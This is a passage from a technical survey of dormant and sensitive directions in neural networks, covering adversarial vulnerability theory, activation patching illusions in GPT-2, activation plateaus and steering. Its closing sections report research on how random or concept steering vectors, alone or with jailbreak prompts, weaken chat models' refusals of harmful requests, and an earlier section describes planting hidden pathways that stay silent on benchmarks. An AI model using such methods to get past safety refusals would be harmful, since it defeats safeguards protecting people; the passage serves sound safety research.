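Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) build a theory on a similar effect in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*. In their data, each cluster of inputs has its own fixed offset outside the dimensions that carry the signal. The network's weights along these offsets act as additional biases during training, and an attacker can exploit these weights. Both layers are trained, and the result doesn't depend on the starting weights. As the number of extra dimensions grows, the largest change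 the attacker has to make to any one coordinate falls towards zero.

Two details limit what this theorem implies about dormant directions. The pushes outside the signal dimensions are no shorter in total length than those within them, so by that measure the extra directions are not unusually potent. The extra directions are also not wholly inactive, because the offsets differ between clusters and therefore between classes.

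To test the theory on images, Haldar and colleagues added grey borders to MNIST digits, which adds dimensions but no information. Wider borders shortened the push needed to change a convolutional network's prediction, until the length levelled off. They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches at three resolutions, from 64 × 64 to 320 × 320 pixels. The largest images had 25 times as many input values as the smallest, but estimates of the data's intrinsic dimension (the number of ways an image can vary locally) hardly changed. The networks trained at higher resolutions were more vulnerable to attack. This result is weaker evidence because the attack had a fixed limit per pixel, so the total push could be five times as long at the highest resolution as at the lowest.

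A low intrinsic dimension also doesn't guarantee that the data leave some dimensions unused, as the frozen-weights argument requires. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but its points span the whole plane, so gradient descent would change the weights along both axes. Melamed and colleagues say it is an open problem whether the theorems extend to curved data.

### Do the unused weights keep their starting values?

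Even when the data leave a dimension entirely unused, whether the weights stay frozen along it depends on the training method. Melamed and colleagues assume plain or stochastic gradient descent, but most large models are trained with Adam, which rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately. Suppose all the data lie on the line through the origin and (2, 1). Plain gradient descent changes the weights only along that line. Adam's first step changes both weights by the same amount, which also moves them along the unused direction (1, −2).

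The theorems also hold the second layer fixed. Training that layer can change the effect of an unused input even if the input's weight doesn't change. Suppose the linear model has an extra weight u, so that its output is u(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), with u starting at 1 and the other weights at (0.1, 3) as before. Gradient descent with small steps ends at about u = 1.6 and w₁ = 1.25, whose product is 2. The weight w₂ is still 3, but a push of 1 along x₂ now moves the output by 4.8, up from 3 before training.

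The fraction of an unused weight that weight decay erases depends on the product of the decay strength, the step size and the number of steps. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) uses by default a step size of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.01, which shrink unused weights by 0.001% per step. At that rate, 1,000 steps remove 1% of an unused weight and 100,000 steps remove 63%. Short training runs would therefore leave most of it in place, while very long ones could erase it. In simulations by Haldar and colleagues, weight decay and smaller starting weights made networks only slightly more robust, which is consistent with their account that training itself produces the weights along the extra dimensions.

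Haldar and colleagues also object that the effect Melamed and colleagues describe would disappear if training ran to convergence. They rely on a theorem that the unused share of the weights tends to zero. With the logistic loss, a standard loss for classification, a network that already classifies every training example correctly can always reduce its loss further by making its outputs larger, so the trained weights keep growing while the unused ones stay the same. The slope along the unused directions doesn't have to shrink, but as the outputs grow, it takes a larger push to change the classification.

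In practice this growth almost stops. The slope of the logistic loss is about 0.00005 at an output of 10 and about 0.000000002 at an output of 20. Melamed and colleagues therefore argue that training effectively ends while the outputs are still modest. Haldar and colleagues accept that the starting weights still matter when training is finite, but doubt that they are the main cause of the vulnerability.

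### Transformers

None of these theorems covers a transformer, but *How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) examines a related question in language models. At a given activation, the paper separates the directions along which nearby activations differ from the perpendicular directions, which lead away from the activations that occur in practice. It then analyses the J-lens, which uses the averaged Jacobian described earlier and the unembedding to convert an intermediate activation into token scores.

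They proved that, under mild technical conditions, altering only how the model responds to the perpendicular directions can change the J-lens scores arbitrarily while leaving its outputs on ordinary inputs the same. They also demonstrated this by training a small set of extra weights that erased concepts from the J-lens scores without changing the model's outputs. A language model's behaviour on ordinary inputs therefore doesn't determine how it responds to unusual internal states.

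However, that response appears to be at least partly structured. When Mackey and colleagues removed the perpendicular part of the Jacobian, the J-lens performed substantially worse, which would be surprising if that part were noise. They attribute its structure to regularisation and to limits on the functions the network can represent. A direction that is perpendicular at one activation may also be in regular use at another, so it need not be dormant over the whole distribution. Their results support the claim that the data leave some of a transformer's behaviour undetermined, but not the claim that its unused weights keep their starting values.

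### Compression and potent directions

Potent directions can also arise when training concentrates a layer's weights. Barsbey and colleagues study networks that are easy to compress because a few neurons, or a few singular values of each weight matrix, account for most of the total weight. Suppose one matrix has 100 singular values of 1, and another has four singular values of 5 and the rest 0. Their weights have the same overall size, because the squared singular values add up to 100 in both, but a push along one of the second matrix's four dominant directions has five times the effect of an equal push in the first.

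To test whether attacks exploit such directions, Barsbey and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST. They held the overall size of the first layer's weights constant and used a penalty to concentrate its singular values. As the singular values became more concentrated, accuracy under attack fell sharply, and the attacks lined up more closely with the dominant directions. Robustness also fell in convolutional networks and transformers. For example, they fine-tuned a Swin Transformer, an image model, to recognise house numbers, with a penalty for spreading its weights over many neurons. The strongest penalty reduced accuracy on ordinary images only from 88.9% to 87.5%, but reduced accuracy under attack from 38.4% to 8.3%.

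Compression also made networks vulnerable to a single perturbation that works on many inputs. Increasing the overall size of the weights made networks easier to attack one input at a time but did not create this vulnerability, which suggests that it comes from a few shared directions.

Sensitivity can be just as concentrated in the input space. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) describes a seven-dimensional subspace of a 784-dimensional input. Removing the part of an adversarial perturbation in this subspace eliminates about two thirds of the perturbation's effect, while doing the same with a random subspace of equal size eliminates almost none.

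However, the dominant directions in compressed networks are probably active rather than dormant. Barsbey and colleagues deleted most of the smaller singular values from MNIST networks and found that the more compressible networks stayed accurate. The remaining directions must therefore carry the information that distinguishes one digit from another. This result applies to the dominant directions as a group, so an individual one could still be inactive. Measuring how much ordinary inputs vary along each direction would show whether any are.

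Compression may even remove dormant directions. A penalty that shrinks singular values can do so along directions that the data don't use without raising the training loss, just as weight decay erases w₂ in the linear example. Barsbey and colleagues raise this possibility as a question for future work. They suggest that compression could improve robustness by making the network less sensitive to directions outside the data, but harm it by strengthening the dominant directions.

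## Dormant pathways found by activation patching

Theorems about small networks can't establish whether trained language models contain dormant directions, but Makelov and colleagues found evidence of one in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019. The direction lay in a layer that contributes almost nothing to the task they were studying.

### The name task and distributed alignment search

The task is indirect object identification. Given "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues (2022) had traced this ability to a small set of attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 mark whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening sentence by writing a signal to the residual stream at the last token. The name mover heads,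 in layers 9 to 11, use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it to the output. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups, but Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from it.

Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, to find a direction that carries the signal. DAS keeps the model's weights fixed and learns a direction v by gradient descent. At each step it patches along v from one prompt into another and compares the output with the one expected if v stores the order of the names. If both prompts have the same order, the patch should leave the answer unchanged, so v is trained to raise the correct name's logit relative to the other name's. It is trained to lower that relative logit if the orders differ, because the patch should then make the model choose the wrong name. Grant and colleagues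 describe a more general form, in which DAS learns an invertible matrix, uses it to convert the activation to new coordinates, swaps a block of them between two inputs, and converts the result back.

DAS selects a direction based only on the outputs that patching produces. Its objective does not require the model to use that direction on ordinary inputs.

Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in the 3,072 hidden neurons of the layer 8 MLP and another in the 768-dimensional residual stream just after that layer. They tested both on sentences with new names, objects and templates. Without a patch, the logit of the correct name is on average 3.5 higher than that of the wrong one, which means odds of about 33 to 1. Their main measure is the fractional decrease in this difference:

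1 − (logit difference after the patch) / (logit difference before it).

At 100%, the model gives the two names equal probability, and above 100% it gives the wrong name a higher probability. Interchange accuracy is the share of patches after which the model predicts the wrong name, as it should if the hypothesis is correct.

| What the patch replaces | Decrease in logit difference | Interchange accuracy |
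|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its rowspace part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its nullspace part only | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its nullspace part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

### Why the pattern reveals a dormant pathway

Patching the whole MLP gives the layer the activation it has on the other prompt. This raises the logit difference slightly, so the layer's natural response to a change in name order doesn't favour the wrong name. Yet replacing only the value along v cuts the difference by 46.7%. On an average prompt, this lowers the difference from 3.5 to about 1.9, and the odds in favour of the correct name from 33:1 to between 6:1 and 7:1.

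The explanation lies in the two parts of v, which are v_null in the nullspace of W_out and v_row in its rowspace. Let n and r be the differences between the two activations along v_null and v_row. The patch adds (n + r)v to the hidden activation, and W_out turns this into

(n + r) W_out v_row.

W_out removes v_null from the vector, but n still helps to set the length of the push.

Patching along v_null alone necessarily has no effect. Patching along v_row alone pushes the stream in the same direction as the full patch, but only by the natural difference along v_row, and the effect drops to 13.5%. If effects are proportional to the size of the push, r accounts for only about 8 of the 46.7 percentage points, and n, a difference that W_out normally discards, accounts for the other 39. The length of v_row is about 0.75 and the separate patch rescales it to 1, so r contributes 13.5 × 0.75² ≈ 7.6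 points.

Makelov and colleagues also measured what the MLP writes to the residual stream along the direction that most affects the name movers' attention. This contribution normally differs only slightly between the two name orders. The patch reverses the difference and makes it much larger, moving the activations outside their natural distribution. The rowspace part is therefore approximately dormant on these prompts, since its natural variation has a small effect but a larger push has a much larger effect.

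Patching the residual direction, by contrast, appears to change a signal that the model itself uses. Every direction in the stream is connected to at least one later head, so Makelov and colleagues defined its nullspace as the 576 dimensions that don't affect where three name movers attend. Removing the part of the learned direction in this nullspace lowers its effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%, close to the 123.6% from patching the whole stream. The direction also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one that most affects the name movers' attention, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors.

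The MLP may not have learned its dormant pathway. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the layer's weights with random matrices, they still found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is plausible because some combination of neurons can write to almost any direction in the stream, and the nullspace of W_out has at least 2,304 dimensions in which the two prompts may differ. Makelov and colleagues expect such pathways in most MLP layers between two components that pass information through the stream. The pathway in GPT-2 need not store any behaviour, because the name movers already respond to the signal it imitates.

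### Changing a fact without finding where it is stored

Makelov and colleagues repeated the experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model. For a pair of facts such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, they trained a direction in an MLP layer so that patching along it made the model name the wrong city. These patches worked, but the effect disappeared when the team patched only the direction's rowspace component. Patching the entire MLP activation barely changed the difference between the two cities' logits.

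Makelov and colleagues then connected these patches to ROME, a method that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 for editing a fact in a model's weights. ROME replaces W_out with W_out + abᵀ, which adds (b·x)a to the layer's output for every hidden activation x. A patch along v also adds a fixed vector, W_out v, multiplied by a number that depends on x. To imitate a ROME edit, they set the value along v to zero and let v have any length. The rowspace part of v makes W_out v point along a, and the nullspace part, which does not affect W_out v, can be chosen so that v·x follows b·x.

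The two interventions closely matched in layers 20 to 35. Without the nullspace part, the imitation failed, with a rewrite score below 0.001 in every case (a score of 1 means the model becomes certain of the new answer). Conversely, for any patch between two prompts, there is a rank-one edit that changes the layer's output in the same way at the patched token.

This offers an explanation for a 2023 finding by Hase and colleagues that ROME works even in layers where the model doesn't seem to store the fact. The edit only needs a layer that can write the new answer to the residual stream. An edit is meant to change the model, so it's fine for it to use a dormant pathway, but its success doesn't show that the fact was stored in that layer.

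### The objections of Wu and colleagues

Wu and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, reject the label "illusion". They first apply the rowspace test to the three-unit toy network, where h₃ carries the signal. The rowspace part of h₃'s direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along only this part from x′ = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains. The direction of h₃ therefore fails the test, even though Makelov and colleagues themselves consider it genuine.

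The 20% figure applies only if the rowspace part keeps its reduced length. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales this part to length 1. Rescaling removes the loss, because the patch then adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) and the output is 5, whereas Wu and colleagues expect it to increase the loss. The misleading direction, the normalised sum of h₁ and h₂, also keeps its full effect with rescaling, and keeps 40% without it. The test can't distinguish the two directions in the toy network because the rowspace there has only one dimension. Wu and colleagues' conclusion still holds after this correction. The test is more informative in GPT-2, whose rowspace has up to 768 dimensions, but a direction that fails it isn't necessarily misleading.

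More broadly, they argue that there is no reason to expect a model's activations to be perpendicular to the nullspace, so even a faithful direction can have a nullspace part. They think the GPT-2 results may be facts about distributed representations, and say that well-supported examples would be interesting evidence of latent causal structure. Both this objection and the one about the rowspace test concern what a successful patch explains, not whether the push changes the output.

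A dormant direction must be potent, so the size of the effect is evidence of whether the pathway exists. Interchange accuracy for the MLP patches was at most 4.2%, although GPT-2 solves 91.6% of the prompts. Wu and colleagues read this as a failure to find any relevant structure, and report accuracies of around 85% in their own work on another model. They also point out that the logit measure can exaggerate effects. Lowering the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a decrease of about 50%, although the prediction stays the same.

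That extreme case doesn't resemble the GPT-2 experiment, in which the odds start at about 33 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually contribute to the same signal, and that three contributions of this size would change the answer. Patching the MLP direction therefore has a strong effect on the logit difference but rarely changes the predicted name. Wu and colleagues obtained closely matching results, with an interchange accuracy of 70% for the residual stream and 4% for the MLP's hidden activation.

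The dormant pathway may also not exist, because the layer could contain a cancelling pair like the one in the toy network. The patch would then separate two signals that were already present, without activating anything dormant. Makelov and colleagues' measurements don't rule this out.

On factual recall, Wu and colleagues object that each direction was fitted to and evaluated on the same pair of facts. Such a direction probably wouldn't generalise, and a model of the computation that only returns the other prompt's answer explains little about recall. The patch still changed the answer for that pair, but dormancy is defined over a distribution of inputs. These patches are therefore weaker evidence of dormancy than the results from the name task, where the test sentences were new.

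### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues raised a more general problem with interventions, which often produce activations unlike any natural ones. Suppose a class's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate of (1, 0) and the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. They proved that exhaustive patching of this kind produces activations outside the natural set for most shapes, the exception being boxes aligned with the axes. In language models, they found such unnatural activations with DAS, patches based on mean differences, and reconstructions from sparse autoencoders.

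They call a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect the computation that a claim is about, for example because it lies in a nullspace. They call it pernicious if the result depends on a hidden pathway that natural activations don't use. The third ReLU in their small network is one such pathway. When they projected the steered activation onto mixtures of natural class A activations, this unit switched off and steering no longer changed the class. The same divergence can be pernicious for a claim about how the network normally works but acceptable for a claim that the intervention controls its behaviour.

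To reduce this divergence, Grant and colleagues penalize the distance between the patched activation and an average of natural activations that should encode the same values. In a synthetic task with ten classes, a search trained on this penalty alone had a measured divergence of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and interchange accuracy stayed above 99%. However, the penalty applies to harmless and pernicious divergence alike, and they had no general method for distinguishing the two.

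To test whether a detector could tell them apart, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. A typical planted unit computes

ReLU(u·x − b),

where x is the input to a later MLP layer, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly higher than the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. The unit is silent on all those prompts, but a patch that pushes x far enough along u activates it. Half of the directions were ones along which x varies a great deal, so a patch had to overshoot the natural range. The others were ones along which x hardly varies.

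Running each patch with the planted units on and off showed whether its success depended on them. Over about 1.4 million interventions, the distance from the patched activation to natural ones was a poor indicator of this dependence. On a task where the model must choose "he" or "she", nearest-neighbour distance ranked a patch that succeeded through a planted pathway above a genuine success with a probability of only 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. The misleading patches tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones, perhaps because a small push is enough to trigger a planted pathway.

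Liu and Chen's detector restricts every later MLP neuron to its natural range and measures how much of the effect disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway drove individual neurons outside their ranges. In a harder version, 128 existing neurons each stayed within their natural ranges and only their combination was unusual. The score then fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. First comparing activations with nearby natural ones helped in several cases but not all.

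DAS often found the planted pathways. In every model, when these pathways involved neurons outside their natural ranges, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on the planted pathways. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, where the natural signal is strong, the share was at most 7%. For GPT-2, penalizing unnatural later activations reduced the share on the pronoun task from at least 98.5% to under 5%, but also somewhat lowered the success rate.

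These results show that an optimiser can use dormant pathways, but not how common such pathways are in unmodified models. In those models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions depended strongly on neurons outside their natural ranges. The exception was a restricted form of DAS that could not use the main natural signal. In one setting, 49 of its 154 successes on subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B showed such dependence. The neurons involved were ones the model normally uses, rather than silent units, and the intervention drove them beyond their usual values.

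The low rates don't rule out dormant pathways. The same test detected 80% to 94% of misleading successes when planted pathways drove neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its range. Liu and Chen also patched the residual stream, whereas Makelov and colleagues found their pathway in the hidden activation of an MLP.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

Patching the learned residual direction in GPT-2 lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, more than the 123.6% from patching the whole residual stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that, to first order, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts, combined, have the opposite effect.

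Suppose two activations differ by Δ = (1, 0), and the gradient of the output is w = (1, 1). Patching the whole activation changes the output by 1. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w changes it by 1.207, because this also changes the second coordinate, which is the same on both inputs. Patching along the perpendicular direction changes the output by −0.207. If w is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole activation has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction still changes the output by 0.5. This is how Makelov and colleagues' misleading patch works.

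Standard DAS objectives reward larger effects and so favour such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS on up to 90 tasks in each of fourteen models. They began at the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has the same effect as replacing the entire input. With the usual cross-entropy objective, DAS exceeded that effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some direction demonstrably could exceed it. The median effect ranged across models from 1.64 to 3.00 times that of patching the whole state. When they changed only the objective, to one that matched the effect of replacing the input, the median difference from that effect was 3%. Most of the excess therefore came from the objective.

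Inside six smaller models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, patching the direction DAS learned had a significant positive effect, but patching the whole state did not, even in combination with another part of the sentence. A dormant pathway would produce this pattern. Most of the effects were small, however. The median was 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input, and nine in ten were below 43%. About three quarters of their total disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz held the later attention weights fixed, so much of it came from changing where the model attends.

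An inflated effect doesn't prove that a direction is dormant. In the example, the second coordinate is the same on both inputs, but it may vary widely on others. Tanyel and Ayvaz compare the sizes of effects, which doesn't show whether a direction is dormant over a whole distribution.

An active direction can also represent something other than what its discoverers think. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* (2026) used DAS to find a subspace for "arithmetic truth" in three instruction-tuned language models, and patching it could correct wrong answers. But the subspace encoded the model's prediction rather than the truth. On new examples, a classifier trained on the subspace predicted the model's own answer perfectly but identified the true answer only at chance.

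### Backup heads and interaction effects

Removing one component can also activate another. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers in the name task, they found eight heads with a notable direct effect on the answer, which they called backup name movers. According to Makelov and colleagues, McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023 that normally dormant backup behaviour in later components can hide the effect of an ablation in large language models. This form of self-repair can make an important component look unimportant, which is the opposite of the error produced by the MLP patch.

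Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured how much a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. They compared two patches:

- **Corrupting a clean run:** the model runs on the original prompt, and the patch gives one head its activation from a prompt without a repeated name.
- **Restoring a corrupted run:** the model runs on the prompt without a repeated name, and the patch gives the head its original activation.

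The interaction effect is the loss from the first patch minus the gain from the second. For one name mover in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, corrupting the head lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, while restoring it raised the difference by 2.575, so the interaction effect was −2.281. This head ranked first by the gain from restoration but twelfth by the loss from corruption.

Across all heads, the two rankings correlated at 0.51 on this task in GPT-2 Small and 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium. When the second prompt only swapped the names, the correlation in GPT-2 Small was 0.92. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero if the later layers respond linearly over the states involved, and that its maximum size grows with the distance between the two activations.

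They also found that the backup heads don't all behave the same way. The effect of one head in layer 10 grew from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers were ablated, and another head changed from harming the answer to helping it. But three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were ablated, so these three are better described as ordinary contributors than as dormant backups.

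Even the first of these heads is closer to a dormant pathway, which carries a signal only after an intervention elsewhere, than to the dormant MLP direction. It has a small effect on ordinary prompts and a larger one when other heads are missing, not when its own activation moves outside its natural range.

Testing components one at a time can miss such dependencies. Wang and colleagues' circuit for this task contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been ablated. Without the circuit, then, those 118 heads together pushed the model towards the wrong name.

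## How rare potent directions are

Pushing along the direction that DAS found in GPT-2's MLP changes the output. Whether the direction is special depends on how much pushes of the same length in random directions change it.

### The perturbation experiment

The experimenter steers a residual-stream activation x along a unit vector d, which gives x + αd, and raises the length α from zero in small steps. At each step the experimenter measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved, usually by their KL divergence. If token i has probability pᵢ without the push and qᵢ with it, the KL divergence is the sum over all tokens of

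pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ).

Suppose a model gives "quiet" a probability of 0.8 and "dark" 0.2. A push that makes both 0.5 produces a KL divergence of 0.19, and one that swaps the two probabilities produces 0.83. If a push leaves the probabilities unchanged, the divergence is 0.

In one experiment in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated an activation near the start of GPT-2 Small towards a random direction while keeping its length fixed. The KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, by which point the activation had moved about two thirds of its own length. They call this flat stretch an activation plateau.

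The KL divergence can't fall below zero, so its curve always starts flat. The evidence for plateaus therefore comes from comparing real activations with synthetic ones, which Heimersheim and Mendel drew from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. When they started from a synthetic activation, the output began to change almost at once.

One proposed explanation is that the model corrects errors. A network that represents more concepts than it has dimensions must tolerate some interference between them, so later layers may ignore small changes along any one concept's direction. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, so a random push of length 10 typically changes the value along a given direction by only about 0.4. If later layers ignored changes below 2, this push would have no effect, while a push of length 10 along a single concept's direction would far exceed the threshold.

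### Choosing a fair baseline

Heimersheim and Mendel also found that pushing a real activation x towards another real activation y changed the output sooner than pushing it towards a synthetic one. This seemed to support the error-correction account, because the difference between two real activations should involve relatively few concepts. But Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that the comparison was flawed because moving x towards y also removes some of x. Halfway, the activation is 0.5x + 0.5y, so the original signal has lost half its strength.

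Their improved baseline pushes x along the difference between two other activations, which leaves x itself in place. When they tested it on about 2 million tokens in layer 6, real activations gave almost the same results as synthetic ones with matching covariance. Heimersheim has since added a note to the original post expressing less confidence in its result on sensitive directions. The finding about plateaus doesn't depend on this comparison.

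Gurnee reported in 2024 that replacing an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder changed GPT-2's predictions much more than moving it the same distance in a uniformly random direction, which suggested that the reconstruction errors were unusually harmful. Lee and Heimersheim's better baseline also reduced this gap. Compared with that baseline, the errors looked roughly normal in layer 6, although the match varied between layers.

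Pushing GPT-2's activations in uniformly random directions had less effect than pushing them in directions with realistic covariance. The model therefore tends to be more sensitive along directions in which its activations normally vary, which are not dormant. A dormant direction that has more effect than uniformly random ones may still have less effect than a typical active direction.

### Are some directions special?

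Sensitivity varies widely between directions in newer models. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found that the most responsive directions they tested had up to about 70 times as much effect on the KL divergence as the least responsive. To test whether directions that seem to represent concepts are more sensitive than mixtures of those directions, they rotated layer 2 activations towards each of two such directions and towards combinations of the two, and recorded the angle at which the response crossed a threshold.

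They summarised the results by an exponent p. If two directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture of them needs a push that is longer by a factor of

2^(1/2 − 1/p).

At p = 2 the factor is 1, so the mixture is as effective as either direction alone. As p grows, the factor approaches 1.41.

| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p |
|---|---|
| Differences between contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 |
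| Most active sparse autoencoder directions | 2.28 |
| Directions that an optimiser chose for their effect | 2.21 |
| Differences between randomly paired activations | 2.05 |
| Directions of greatest variance | 2.03 |
| Uniformly random directions | 2.03 |

Contrast directions also had p above 2 in five other models. Their advantage over mixtures is small, since at the mean p of 2.42 an even mixture needs a push about 6% longer. The true advantage could be larger, because the contrast directions may only approximate the ones the model uses. In a toy network with known concept directions, p was 3 to 3.4 along the true directions, which corresponds to a push 12% to 15% longer for an even mixture. When the tested directions were moderately misaligned, p fell to between 2.3 and 2.6.

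Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that the plateaus may not come from error correction. Training could have made the model robust in some more general way, or later layers could be moving unusual activations back to the region that natural ones occupy.

### Stable regions and their boundaries

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues mapped where plateaus end. They took the activations A and B that two prompts produce after the first layer, then ran the model from 50 evenly spaced points on the line between A and B. At each point they measured how far the last layer's activation had moved from its value at A.

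One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". Their most likely continuations are "quiet" and "a". In Qwen2-0.5B, the output for dissimilar pairs like this one stayed nearly constant, jumped, and then stayed nearly constant again. For similar pairs, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a roughly even rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that dissimilar prompts lie in different stable regions, where the output hardly changes, and that similar prompts often share a region.

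They repeated the measurement on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. The curves were almost straight in untrained OLMo models and developed a jump that grew steeper during training. The jump was also steeper in larger models, both in OLMo (1 and 7 billion parameters) and in Qwen2 (0.5 to 7 billion). Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma, although Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later measured plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

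A push along a potent direction may have little effect until it crosses a sharp boundary. Before that point, the gradient can also fail to reveal the direction's potency, as with the switched-off ReLU in the earlier examples. The experimenter has to try pushes of different lengths, and the distance to the boundary may differ between prompts. Janiak and colleagues crossed their boundaries by moving between two states that real prompts produce, so a boundary does not necessarily separate ordinary behaviour from hidden behaviour.

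*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar structure in three newer models. The researchers moved activations around a circle centred on the origin and measured how fast the output of a few layers changed with the angle. The output changed slowly near natural activations, and a barrier, where it changed faster, usually separated one natural activation from another. Synthetic activations generally had no such barrier between them. The barrier's height distinguished natural pairs from synthetic ones with a score of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

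Finlayson and colleagues argue that steering works by moving an activation across a barrier into another basin, their term for a region in which the layers draw activations together. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they found one basin for refusals and another for compliant answers. In their example, moving the activation into the refusal basin at only the first token of a reply made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue.

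In a more systematic test, Llama 3.1 8B was steered from English to Chinese. The push length was chosen for each activation to reach the middle of the neighbouring basin. On web text, the model then produced a non-Chinese token 6.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed length and 18.7% for an untuned one. Most of the improvement over the untuned length came from tuning a single fixed length, but the remaining gain suggests that the right length varies between activations.

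### Random pushes that weaken refusals

Plateaus suggest that most random pushes are harmless, yet some disable a safety behaviour. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered chat models as the models responded to 100 harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench. The models complied with none of the requests without steering, but random steering raised compliance to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and prompt.

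In the main experiment, Korznikov and colleagues tried 1,000 random directions on every harmful request, adding the same vector at each token in a middle layer. The vector was 0.75 times the average length of an activation in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.5 times in Qwen2.5-7B. Llama complied in 4.6% of cases and Qwen in 3.8%. Another language model judged the answers and counted incoherent ones as safe. When people checked 100 answers that it had labelled harmful, they agreed with the label on 94.

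These pushes are long. A random vector is nearly perpendicular to the activation, so adding one with 0.75 times the activation's length turns the activation by about 37 degrees. In GPT-2, a turn of that size would be close to the edge of the plateau, though the models and layers differ. Yet the push lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than one percentage point, so testing general ability would not have revealed the change in refusals.

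Random pushes can make a model comply with some requests even if their average effect is zero. Suppose the model refuses a request as long as some internal score stays above a threshold, and random pushes change that score by normally distributed amounts with a mean of zero. If the score starts 1.7 standard deviations above the threshold, about 4.5% of pushes lower it far enough for the model to comply. A margin of 1.1 standard deviations would give 14%, and a margin of 3.1 would give 0.1%. Korznikov and colleagues found about this range in Llama, from 13% for requests involving fraud to 0.1% for the most resistant categories.

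Different pushes can work on different prompts because the direction that lowers the score fastest may depend on the prompt. Korznikov and colleagues found that vectors that worked in one category were rarely much more likely than average to work in another.

They also report that 387 of the 1,000 random vectors worked on at least five requests in Llama, which they take as a sign that the weakness is widespread. But each vector was tried 100 times. If all the vectors were equally potent and every attempt had an independent 4.6% chance of success, about 490 of them would succeed at least five times. The result is therefore not evidence that those 387 directions are unusually potent.

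However, there is some evidence of a shared weakness. Averaging 20 random vectors that had each worked on one request produced a vector that quadrupled the compliance rate on the other 99 requests, on average across models. Averaging cancels the vectors' differences and strengthens what they share. Compliance rose from 5.7% to 63.4% in Falcon3-7B but fell in Qwen2.5-32B.

### Side effects of meaningful steering vectors

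In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, steering with sparse autoencoder directions weakened refusals about as much as steering with random ones, even when the autoencoder directions represented harmless concepts such as brand identity. Other groups have found similar side effects with steering vectors built from contrasting examples. These studies support the broader concern about steering, but they don't replicate the result for random directions.

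*Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that vectors meant to make a model more compliant or make it respond in the JSON data format also weakened its refusals. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested vectors for traits such as sycophancy in six models. Steering alone usually changed the success rate of harmful requests by less than 15 percentage points. Steering combined with simple jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around refusals, raised the rate by up to 57 points in some cases and lowered it by up to 50 in others.

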